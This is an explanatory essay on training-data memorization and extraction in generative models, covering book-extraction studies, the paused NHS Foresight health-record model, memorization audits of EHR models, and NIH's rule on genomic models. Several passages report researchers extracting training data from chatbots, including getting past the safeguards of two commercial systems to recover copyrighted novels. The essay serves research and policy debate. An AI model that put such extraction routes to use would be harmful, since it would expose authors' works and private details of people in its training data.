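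The definition excludes some outputs that people may mind just as much. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced a recognisable picture that matched no training image. They did not count it as memorized, but noted that such pictures could still harm someone's privacy. A model with a low extraction rate may therefore still be able to depict or imitate people.

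*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that training data can be extracted from chatbots too. With $200 spent on queries to ChatGPT, researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of it, including personal information about dozens of individuals.

### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues wanted to know how much of a particular book a model holds, since averages over a whole training set give little information about that. For each of 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, they moved a 100-token window through 200 books, ten characters at a time, and measured q at every position.

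Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in the collection the books came from. But it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. For the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, whose author was suing Meta, memorized text covered less than 0.4% of the book at each of the three probability levels the team reported.

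Recovering many short passages is different from recovering a book, because the tester has to supply half of each passage to get the other half. The team therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel and had it continue from its own output, with a little code to move it from one chapter to the next. The model produced nearly the entire book. Its output scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

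Llama's base model has no safeguards against this, but commercial chatbots do. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They tried to recover 13 books and counted only text that came back in the right order in nearly verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. Two systems continued the books when asked, and the researchers got past the safeguards that at first stopped the other two.

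| System | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Cost of the main run | Did the researchers have to defeat safeguards to start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the researchers used different settings for each and report the most successful run. Most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. They did not get past the opening of *The Duchess War* on any system. The same was true of a novel published in July 2025, which they included as a control because the systems were very unlikely to have trained on it.

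GPT-4.1's low figure shows why extraction and memorization need separate names. The system refused to continue after the first chapter, but as Ahmed and colleagues point out, it may still have memorized the rest. Such a safeguard controls what users see without changing the model's parameters.

### What makes memorization more or less likely

Repetition most clearly raises the chance that a model will reproduce text from its training data. Carlini and colleagues found one web page that listed many links to the discussion site Reddit, some dozens of times. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link they tested that appeared at least 33 times and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The medium version reproduced about half as many. The smallest reproduced none until the researchers gave it part of the link, and then only the one that appeared 359 times.

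Larger models tend to memorize more, but by one of Cooper and colleagues' measures, a model with 12 billion parameters had memorized slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B had. Training choices matter too, since models of similar size from different companies differ widely in how much of the same book they memorize. A longer prompt also makes extraction easier. The team could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

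The way a model generates text also affects how much of its training data can be recovered. Most language models write from left to right, while a diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Luo, Yu and colleagues trained one of each kind on the same data, both with 1.1 billion parameters, and then trained both further on emails from the energy company Enron. They tested the models on 3,000 passages that ended just before an email address, and counted the addresses each model had at least an even chance of producing in 10,000 attempts. The count was 213 for the left-to-right model. For the diffusion model, it was 16 when the model filled in one token at a time and zero when it filled in all the blanks at once. A diffusion model with 8 billion parameters had a count of 179, so the design reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

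Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates before training. They have to check for repetition within documents as well as across them. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's data, but this left the Reddit links, which were all repeated within one page. Developers can also filter out personal details, although they will always miss some.

Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that the finished model would be nearly the same without any one record. During training, the developer limits how far each record can move the parameters and adds random noise. This usually makes the model less accurate and training slower. The guarantee covers only what the developer treats as one record, and on the web, one person's details may be spread over several pages that nobody has linked. A hospital, by contrast, could use the patient numbers in its files to protect all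 of a patient's letters together.

Many developers build on a model that someone else has trained, so they can't change the original training. *You Don't Need All That Attention: Surgical Memorization Mitigation in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a method for these developers that steers an image model away from memorized pictures during generation. This protects people from leaks through the developer's own service, but anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the method.

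### Does the model contain its training data?

Cooper and colleagues think that a language model can hold general patterns from most of its training data and nearly verbatim copies of some of it. In their view, both sides in copyright lawsuits oversimplify when authors describe the models as giant copying machines and companies say that the models hold only statistical correlations.

Some argue that a trained model holds copies of its training data. If it outputs a long and unusual passage that the prompt did not supply, chance can't plausibly explain the match, so the information must have come from the parameters. Others argue that the parameters contain no separate passage that anyone could point to, and that the text appears only when someone runs the model with a suitable prompt and perhaps picks the right output from hundreds. Nasr and colleagues took no side. They claimed only that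 people could get the model to generate near-copies, and noted that lawyers and engineers still disagreed on whether it "contains" the originals.

The need to run the model is a weak objection, since a compressed file is also unreadable until a program unpacks it. How much the user contributes matters more. Someone who needs 1,000 attempts also needs the original to know which attempt was right. Even then, the recovery is mostly due to training, since Llama is at least a trillion times more likely to produce a passage at the 0.1% threshold than the best matches in the 2025 novel it had never seen.

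In some cases the user contributes almost nothing, since a few opening words cannot specify a whole novel. For images, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) used no prompt at all in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*. For thousands of rounds, they added noise to a picture and let Stable Diffusion remove it, without using captions or looking at the training data. The process kept settling on particular images, including one of a room with a yellow chair, which persisted for more than 2,000 rounds. Online shops had used this room as a template for displaying art, and an earlier study had traced it to duplicated training images. The parameters must hold the room in some form, because neither the researchers nor the starting picture supplied it.

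It does not follow that a model contains everything it was trained on. Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters and learned from 160 million images, which leaves fewer than six parameters per image. It has no room for usable copies of them all. Whether a model contains someone's data is therefore a question about that person's data and that model, and an experiment can sometimes answer it. (Courts and regulators have reached their own conclusions about what this means in law.)

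Bad measurements can exaggerate how much a model has memorized. Cooper criticised *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after further training. The paper counted matches as short as five words and pooled them over 100 outputs for every excerpt. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries of the text the models were supposed to recall. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a marsh, a capable model may well write a matching phrase without having memorized it. The paper did not run the same measurement on books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how many matches were accidental.

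Cooper helped develop the rival measures and so has a stake in the argument, but the paper's figures support the criticism. For 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports that the model memorized 20–51% of the book, although no output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, of hundreds of words, are real, and that models can be copies of what they have memorized. The criticism is about how much the models memorized, and it applies equally to anyone who uses short matches and revealing prompts to test a model on patients' letters.

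### From famous books to ordinary people

Harry Potter is all over the internet in pirated copies, quotations and fan sites, unlike an ordinary person's letter. The evidence on books suggests that this difference greatly affects what models memorize, since the books they memorize in full are mostly popular ones, and the passages that several companies' models have all memorized are often famous quotations. The pictures that Sharma and Martiniani recovered were also mostly stock photographs, watermarks and web templates.

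Carlini and colleagues recovered some random strings from GPT-2 that each came from only one document, but the model had still been trained on them many times. Each string appeared at least ten times in its document, and OpenAI had gone through the training data about 12 times, so even the least repeated string came up about 120 times in training.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested more directly whether models reproduce ordinary people's details. They took names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the public web text that three models had trained on. When they gave the largest model the 100 tokens preceding an email address, it completed the address about 1.1% of the time. For phone numbers, the rate was 0.23%.

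They then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt by finding the longest run of characters the two shared. This run covered about 90% of the email address on average in the successful cases, compared with 50% in the failures. Many of the phone numbers came back only because the prompt included a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers left out the cases with strong clues, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

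A model can output a person's details without having learned them from that person's data. If it predicts that Anna Larsen's email address is anna.larsen@ followed by her employer's domain, it would probably predict the same address if her page had never been in the training data. The prediction may still expose her to unwanted messages, but training on her page did not cause that. Training would be the cause if the model revealed a diagnosis it had memorized, because nobody can work that out from her name.

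The result is reassuring about people who appear once or twice in a huge collection of web pages, but less so about people in smaller, more repetitive collections. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the researchers tested contact details, not letters or life stories. The Enron experiment is closer to what a hospital might do, since it involved further training on one organisation's correspondence, and there the ordinary model could produce 7% of the email addresses. Some of those may have been guesses from names, because the researchers excluded prompts containing other email addresses but not prompts containing names. Doctors copy text from one letter to the next, so even an obscure patient's name, address and history may appear dozens of times in the training data. Tests on models trained on patient records are therefore more informative here than tests involving novels.

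### Analysis that can return a letter

Unlike a regression table, a generative model can sometimes reproduce a person's letter from its training data. Securing the database therefore does not protect a patient if a model that can reproduce their letter is shared outside the institution.

Training is still an analysis, not an intervention, even when training data can be extracted from the model. Some ordinary analyses also expose people. For example, a table may show that one person in a small town has a rare disease. Statisticians merge or hide that cell, but they don't conclude that making the table was an experiment on that person. Similarly, handing out a model can amount to handing out some of the records it was trained on.

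Extraction is also relevant to whether adjusting parameters counts as recording a chart, which the wording of exemption 4 leaves open. If a model completes a named patient's letter word for word, the investigators will find it hard to argue that they kept no identifiable record of it.

Before sharing a model outside the hospital, its developers can calculate q for every passage, because they have the letters. They should give the ethics board the results for the most exposed patients as well as the average, since Llama's average was 0.6% even though it had memorized the whole of *1984*. A high q would show that the model has memorized someone's letter, but a low q would be weaker evidence that the letter is safe, because a longer prompt might still extract it, as happened with most of *Beloved*.

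## Foresight: 57 million English health records and a generative model

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a generative model called Foresight on the health records of about 57 million people in England. They contacted none of the patients, used records without names or addresses, and kept the model inside a computer system run by National Health Service (NHS) England. NHS England still paused the project in June 2025, after family doctors objected that some of the data came from a collection meant for COVID-19 research.

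### From medical history to forecast

Foresight learns to predict the next event in a medical history, much as a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares it to an auto-complete function for medical timelines.

The NHS records diagnoses, operations and medications as standard codes. The developers treat each code as a token and arrange each patient's tokens in chronological order. The sequence also includes fixed facts about the patient, markers for calendar time (such as 2018 or 2020) and the patient's advancing age, according to *Foresight*, a set of slides by one of the developers (Ellershaw, 2025). There are about 40,000 different tokens.

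Suppose a patient's sequence reads, in words: woman, 2019, age 61, type 2 diabetes, metformin, 2020, age 62, COVID-19, admitted to hospital. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats, which produces one possible future for this patient. If she has a heart attack within a year in 8 of 100 futures, her estimated risk is 8%. The model can estimate her risk of any other coded disease without further training.

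The developers used the design of Llama, Meta's language model, but started from random parameters. Everything Foresight's 243 million parameters encode about illness therefore came from NHS records, not web pages. Training took four days on eight graphics processors in the UK. Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, for *The Observer*, that Meta had no access to the patient data.

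An earlier version of Foresight used records from two London NHS trusts and a public collection of American hospital data. It also used doctors' notes, after software had converted the important details into standard medical concepts. According to the first paper, *Foresight* (2022), an ethics committee had approved one of the trusts' databases for "secondary data analysis", and patients could opt out. So training this version counted as analysis, at least for that database.

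### Records collected for the pandemic

The national version used eight linked data sets, including GP (family doctor) records, hospital admissions and vaccinations. NHS England reports more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Ellershaw's slides give about 8 billion, and *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 13 billion from 51 million patients. The figures may differ because the three documents describe different stages of the work.

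The GP records caused the dispute. The NHS began collecting them centrally in 2020 for pandemic work. According to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by the medical confidentiality campaign group medConfidential, they contain the entire coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out through their practice. England also has a national opt-out for patients who do not want their records used beyond their own care, but the NHS did not apply it to pandemic work. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for projects that really were about the pandemic.

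The COVID-19 restriction is undisputed. Ellershaw's slides state repeatedly that the data were available only for COVID-19 research. Real World Data Science's *NHS foundation AI* (2025), an outside commentary, describes them as data released during the pandemic "for research specifically on covid".

The researchers worked in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved users can analyse records but not take them away. NHS staff check results before release to make sure nobody could use them to identify a patient. The model must also stay inside the environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the records, the model or its outputs.

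This arrangement addresses much of the risk that extraction experiments have revealed in public models. A journalist or a marketing firm cannot prompt Foresight, and the people who can are under contract and supervision. The arrangement does not settle whether the researchers were entitled to train the model.

### The announcement and the pause

The universities and their partners announced Foresight on 7 May 2025. In the announcement, as published by the London research centre NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), they wrote that predicting events early "could enable targeted intervention". The intervention would come later, when a doctor or planner acted on a forecast.

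Chris Tomlinson, the lead researcher, argued for using the whole population's records. A model meant to help patients with all conditions "needs to have seen that during training", Tomlinson said in NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, and research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases. This is a good argument for including them, but a rare disease makes a patient easier to recognise in de-identified data, so the people with the most to gain from inclusion also run the greatest privacy risk.

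On 29 May, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners emailed NHS England to recommend pausing the project and to ask it to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The doctors had a legal interest because, as *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains, each GP practice is the "data controller" for its patients' records. The practice decides how to share them and is accountable for the decision.

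David Wrigley of the British Medical Association said that GPs "were not aware" that anyone was using the pandemic data to train an AI model. Kamila Hawthorne, then chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, said that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data "beyond what they've given permission for". Nobody had asked each patient to agree to the pandemic collection either. Patients were included by default, and their protection was a public promise about how the NHS would use their records.

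NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. It told Digital Health News (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025) that a data sharing agreement with a consortium of researchers covered the work, and that the GP Profession Advisory Group had reviewed this agreement. That group includes members of the two bodies that had complained.

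### Who had approved what

medConfidential's complaint, dated 6 July 2025, appears to contradict this. The campaigners said that Foresight had gone neither to the GP group nor to NHS England's Advisory Group for Data, which gives independent advice on requests for data. But both accounts could be true. The complaint quotes minutes recording that the GP group had discussed the consortium's application in June 2020 and July 2021, and it dates the start of Foresight to 2023. The GPs' representatives had therefore reviewed a research programme on cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 before anyone proposed to train a national AI model under it.

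A board at the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre made the decisions on individual projects in the programme. The centre is part of the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). When it announced Foresight, the British Heart Foundation said that the centre had arranged access "through rigorous approval processes". Members of the public took part in these processes. medConfidential objected that a research organisation was approving its own consortium's projects, outside the checks that NHS England had told the public it would apply.

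According to medConfidential's account of the Advisory Group's minutes, NHS England soon suspended Foresight and ended the centre's power to approve new projects. The group then examined the centre's pending projects and at first did not support most of them. This is evidence that the centre's standards were looser than the group's, but we can't infer from it how the group would have judged Foresight. medConfidential wrote that Foresight "could have been done safely" under the agreed procedures.

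The complaint also disputed how effective de-identification had been. It said that NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code but left everything else unchanged. The record of a woman who has given birth three times would still show the dates of all three births, and hardly anyone else in England would have the same three dates. Somebody who knew them could find her record and read every diagnosis linked to her code. For this reason, UK guidance treats such coded records as personal data, whereas an American investigator without the key to the code could often say that research on them involves no human subjects.

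The example shows what a dishonest researcher inside the secure environment could do with the database, but not what the model would reveal, which depends on what it retained in training.

### Was it COVID-19 research?

There is a reasonable case that Foresight was COVID-19 research. The team planned to measure how well it predicted the direct and indirect effects of the pandemic, including the risk of about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after an infection or over the year 2023. COVID-19 affects many organs, and lockdowns delayed treatment for nearly all conditions, so a study of its indirect effects needs broad data. NHS England's case study also lists uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" as future aims, which implies that the existing work was COVID-19-related.

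The case against rests partly on how the researchers and their partners described the project. The press briefing summary in the Science Media Centre's *Foresight AI* refers to predicting "future health risks" in general, and medConfidential points out that it did not mention the restriction. Ellershaw's slides list three aims for the project: first, to show that the NHS can train AI models on national data; second, to predict COVID-19 outcomes; and third, to stimulate debate about using NHS data to improve all patient care.

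Part of the difficulty is that Foresight's training was not specific to any one disease. A regression fitted to predict deaths from COVID-19 predicts nothing else, so its purpose is built into the analysis. Foresight's training raised the probability the model gave to whatever event came next in each record, whether that was COVID-19, a broken wrist or a prescription for an antidepressant. The training run could have been the same if the team had wanted a model of heart disease. A COVID-19 restriction can still limit which records go in, who may use the model and what they may ask it, but it doesn't make the parameters specific to COVID-19.

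Training Foresight was not an intervention by the US definitions. The doctors argued that using data for a purpose other than the promised one is wrong even if nobody touches or speaks to the patient; they did not argue that the training was an intervention. Exemption 4 of the Common Rule does not take their objection into account, so a US ethics board could have found that a project like Foresight qualified without asking what patients had been told in 2020.

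### The regulator's finding and the 2026 preprint

The ICO's investigation report does not appear to be public. *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the regulator's log of information requests, records that in September 2025 the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight. Most of what is known about the outcome comes from the complainant. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a 2026 post about another project, the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, so the complaint against the charity no longer had a basis. The ICO also accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, though medConfidential says the ICO found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules.

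In August 2026, the researchers published a preprint about the model. It directs people who want access to the data to an HDR UK email address. medConfidential, which quotes the preprint at length, thinks this undermines what HDR UK told the regulator. The address is weak evidence, because whoever answers enquiries may not be the one who decides. The preprint also credits an HDR UK scientist with having "coordinated approvals". medConfidential takes this to mean that the scientist gave the approvals, but the phrase is also consistent with what HDR UK told the regulator.

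According to the preprint, by the time of the pause the team had trained several versions of the model, one of them on the full training data, and had made predictions for test patients and begun to score them. The team had not yet asked to export the results from the secure environment, so the preprint contains none, according to medConfidential.

medConfidential asks what the claims of 2025 were based on, if nobody outside the environment had seen any results. Most of the announcement concerned what the model might do one day, which needs no results. NHS England's case study went further and said that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", and there is still no published figure to support that. Anyone weighing the project's benefits against patients' privacy therefore has to guess at the benefits.

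medConfidential says the project remains paused, and its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has submitted it for approval since. Meanwhile, the rules for the data have loosened. In November 2025, MediFormatica carried a report that the government planned to open the pandemic GP data to other research, under a direction called "GP Data for Consented Research". medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* says that a minister has since signed a direction giving data to UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers. That would not obviously help Foresight, because its 57 million patients had not volunteered.

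### Remembering a patient or predicting one

medConfidential also complained that the team had not worked out how to prove that the model contained no personal data. Outsiders cannot test this, because they cannot reach the model. The nearest public evidence comes from smaller models trained on MIMIC-IV, a de-identified collection of records from a Boston hospital. Researchers can obtain these records, so they know exactly which patients a model has been trained on.

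Testing such a model is harder than testing one trained on novels, because medical histories are full of predictable sequences. Diabetics often get metformin, and a patient in intensive care will have another blood test in the morning. A model can correctly complete the record of a patient who wasn't in its training data because it has learned how illness and hospitals usually work.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with tuberculosis. A good model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss. It should not flag it in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain just because the training data included that patient's record, which lists tuberculosis. Both predictions may be correct, but only the second would come from a memorized record.

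The most direct way to tell the two apart is to compare patients in the training data with patients whose records the developers held out. If the model correctly predicts depression for 16% of both groups, training on someone's record has not made that person's depression easier to discover. If it does so for 30% of the training patients and 16% of the others, the extra 14 points come from memorization.

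A correct prediction can still harm someone. An insurer that learns of a likely psychiatric illness may not care whether the model memorized it or inferred it, but the two call for different remedies. Removing a woman's record from the training data prevents the model from memorizing it but does little to stop the model from inferring her illness, because it can learn the same pattern from everyone else's records.

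### Six tests of one model

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model that can generate patient histories. They assumed an attacker who could only send the model prompts and varied how much of a patient's record the attacker already knew.

The researchers first compared generated histories with the real ones. The more of a record they gave the model, the more closely its output matched the rest. But the closest matches were mostly short histories of routine laboratory results, often normal. The model also produced rare codes less often than they occur in the data, which is somewhat reassuring because rare codes are the most likely to identify a patient.

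The second test looked for sensitive diagnoses in three categories. The researchers removed any code directly related to the condition from the prompt, generated many continuations and counted how often the condition appeared. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The researchers also flagged every case in which the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

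| Information in the prompt | AUROC, infectious disease | AUROC, substance abuse | AUROC, mental health | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.706 | 0.669 | 63 |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.681 | 60 |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 | 387 |

Age was the only demographic fact the model used, and the model never flagged a diagnosis from age alone, so someone who knew only a neighbour's age would learn almost nothing about the neighbour from it. When the model was given 50 codes from a person's hospital record, between 41% and 72% of the cases it flagged were correct, depending on the category. But an attacker who has those 50 codes already knows a great deal about the person.

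The flagged cases differ in how clearly the prompt pointed to the prediction. In one, the prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. In another, the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had been transferred to the emergency department and discharged soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues saw no relevant clue in the prompt and singled the case out for further investigation.

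This is doubtful evidence of memory. Falls are unusual at 48, and heavy drinking is a common cause of them, so a doctor might well ask about alcohol. The case also only just passed the 30% threshold. A comparison with the model's answers for similar patients it had never been trained on would help, but this test did not include one.

Another of the six tests addresses the problem by changing personal details. The researchers took prompts that had produced a sensitive diagnosis and altered the patient's age. They reason that if a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model had probably memorized one person's record. In the two cases they plot, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which points to a general pattern. The model was less likely to predict alcohol abuse for older people, as one would expect if it had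 learned how drinking problems vary with age.

The test can err in both directions. Age sometimes matters for good medical reasons, so a changed prediction doesn't necessarily mean the model memorised the patient's record. And a model that did memorise it might still identify the record from an unusual combination of codes after the age is changed, and make the same prediction, so the test would miss the memorisation.

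The remaining tests found little. A classifier could not recover sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal summaries of patients (AUROC around 0.5). A test of whether particular records had been in the training data found no statistically significant difference. When the researchers gave the model diagnoses that occurred only once in the data, they found two worrying cases, but in both the rare code (dependence on sedatives, for example) already practically named the sensitive condition.

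### Planting a secret that medicine cannot predict

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found a cleaner way to separate memory from prediction. They trained a model on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients after adding a randomly chosen label, A or B, to the end of each record. Because the labels were random, medical knowledge could not help the model guess them. If it guessed them better than chance for the patients it was trained on, it must have retained something about those individuals.

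The model did slightly better than chance on patients in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.512 early in training and 0.549 at the point where it best predicted new patients' records. An AUROC of 0.549 means that, given one patient labelled A and one labelled B, the model would correctly tell which was which about 55 times in 100. For held-out patients it stayed at chance, as expected.

The effect was small for each patient and spread over many, so an attacker who wanted to know a particular patient's label would have learned almost nothing. The model gave at least a modestly higher probability to the right label for 30,529 patients and to the wrong one for 22,311. It gave a label a probability above 75% for only two of the 228,508 patients, and one of those two labels was wrong.

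A weak result like this could also mean that the test is bad at detecting memorization. To check, Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted a model by training it on 1,000 patients until it had learned their records rather than general patterns. The model recovered these patients' labels almost perfectly (the AUROC rounds to 1.000) but was still at chance for held-out patients. The test can therefore detect strong memorization.

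They also ran a more realistic attack on a model trained on the original records. For 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with depression, they gave the model the shortest opening of each record that no other training patient shared, and generated 20 continuations. At the same stage of training, depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients. It also appeared in 11–12% of those for patients without depression, so the output mostly reflected how common depression is.

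Stibbe and colleagues acknowledge limits to this attack. The prompts were short and held little medical information. In about a third of the patients, the first depression code came after the 1,000th entry, which could put it beyond the part of the record the model generated. When the researchers supplied 320 to 400 tokens and asked for the next 100, the model did 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on training patients than on held-out ones. This agrees with the evidence from the labels that the model memorised some data, but very little.

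### What the tests suggest about Foresight

These results make it less likely that Foresight could reproduce an ordinary patient's history. It has about four parameters per patient, compared with about 217 in the model Stibbe and colleagues trained. The difference per recorded event is smaller, roughly sevenfold, because the Boston records are longer. By either measure, Foresight has less capacity for storing individual records than that model, which retained very little of them.

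But averages can hide the risk to the most exposed patients. A model might more easily memorize an unusual and repetitive record, and a population of 57 million contains many unusual records. The team also hopes to add clinicians' notes, which, unlike codes, can contain names and distinctive sentences. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which basic probes failed to recover patients' identifiers from a language model trained on clinical notes. The researchers in that study warned that more advanced attacks might succeed.

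medConfidential has written that models like Foresight embed patient data "in a way no one can check". The Boston experiments show that this is too pessimistic. The Foresight team already had test patients, so someone with access to the secure environment could compare the model's performance on them with its performance on training patients. The random labels would require training a second model, which took four days the first time. Both tests produce a handful of aggregate figures that NHS staff could check and release without letting the model out.

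A good result would also be relevant to whether the model itself counts as personal data, a separate legal question. It would not resolve the GPs' objection, which was to the use of COVID-19 records to train a general model, whether or not Foresight memorized any patient's data.

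## Whether the trained model itself counts as people's data

The Foresight team had to keep its model inside NHS England's secure environment, as if it were a set of patient records. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, now requires something similar for generative models trained on certain genetic data. European regulators disagree about whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The answer determines whether the people in the training data have any legal protection against what happens to the model after training.

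### NIH's rule for genomic models

NIH keeps genetic data from many studies in controlled-access repositories. Researchers apply to use the data for a stated project and, if NIH approves, accept a contract called a Data Use Certification. They may not share the data, or "Data Derivatives" made from it, with anyone not named in their application, and they must destroy what they hold when the project closes.

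In March 2025, NIH extended this contract to generative models. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, 2025) classifies a model that approved users develop from controlled-access data, and the model's parameters, as Data Derivatives. Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. They can ask to renew an expiring project to keep using the model.

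NIH gave its reasons two months later in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). It wrote that generative models may "memorize and leak underlying data", which creates risks when researchers keep or share the models. Its examples of research on the problem included the experiment that extracted training data from ChatGPT for $200.

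A leaked genome is worse than a leaked phone number. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can replace their genome, that a few hundred variants are enough to identify a person, and that the sequence also exposes relatives who never consented. Its experiments found measurable memorization in every type of genomic model tested. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes recovering long training sequences from Evo 2 7B, a model that anyone can download. Neither paper used the genomes of patients in NIH's repositories, so they support the worry but don't show that any participant has been exposed. Matches are also harder to interpret than in text, because related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a model may produce a real sequence without having memorized it.

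NIH's rule is stricter than the Common Rule, although both come from the same department. Controlled-access data normally has no names attached, so under the Common Rule a researcher who trains a model on it will often have no human subjects and need no ethics review. NIH's rule still requires that researcher to delete the model at the end of the project.

The contract also closes a gap in exemption 4, whose promises bind only the original investigators. Everyone who may lawfully hold a copy of a model trained on controlled-access genomes has accepted the same terms.

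This protection makes scientific results harder to check. If a team publishes a result and then destroys the model, nobody else can check the result on that model. Another approved team could train a new one, but this takes time and money and may not give identical parameters. NIH's rule also applies however little a model has memorized, so a team would have to delete its model even if thorough testing found no memorized data.

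### A temporary pause without final guidance

NIH called the restrictions a temporary pause and said it planned to issue guidance on how researchers could keep and share models. It asked for comments by July 2025 on how serious the risk of leaks was and which techniques might reduce it.

In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a draft policy on controlled-access data in general. The draft lists eleven types of human data that NIH-funded researchers would have to protect, including genomes, health records and scans of the head. It doesn't mention generative models, but two of its passages suggest how NIH might treat them.

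NIH suggested that "genomic summary results", such as how common a variant is among thousands of patients, typically don't need access controls. A model's parameters are also the output of an analysis across many people, and they differ from summary results mainly in how much they may reveal about one person. A model shown to have memorized nothing would therefore be hard to distinguish from a table of frequencies on privacy grounds.

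The other passage concerns imputation servers. A laboratory often measures only some of a person's genetic variants, and imputation fills in the rest by comparing them with a reference panel of more complete genomes. On one NIH-approved server, researchers upload their data and receive encrypted results but never the reference panel, and the server deletes the data after seven days. NIH proposed letting approved users run such servers with panels they had built from controlled-access data, provided that they guard against known attacks, meet NIH's security standards, and have a federal agency fund or operate the server. Researchers could similarly let others query a generative model without giving them its parameters. This would prevent others from copying the model but not from extracting data through prompts, so someone would still have to test what it reveals.

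NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) lists 142 responses to the draft. Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that scientists with fewer resources could not readily meet the security requirements, which would effectively stop them from sharing data. Susan Tapert of the University of California San Diego argued that the government wrote the underlying security standard for sensitive government information, not for de-identified research data. The Association of American Medical Colleges called the proposals a "tremendous burden" and wanted risk-based rules.

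These objections were about securing data sets, but they apply at least as strongly to models, since the pause makes no allowance for risk. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) came closer to addressing models when it urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments. Other scientists could then check a model without its being released, but only if NIH let somebody keep it after the project closes.

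NIH has not finalised the draft. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still described it as under consideration in late November 2026. NIH does not appear to have issued its promised guidance on generative models either, so the temporary pause has lasted more than 20 months.

### Hamburg: language models store no personal data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers "personal data", meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This is broader than the Common Rule's category of identifiable private information because it includes facts the person has made public. If a model contains personal data, then storing, copying or running the model is "processing", which requires a legal basis.

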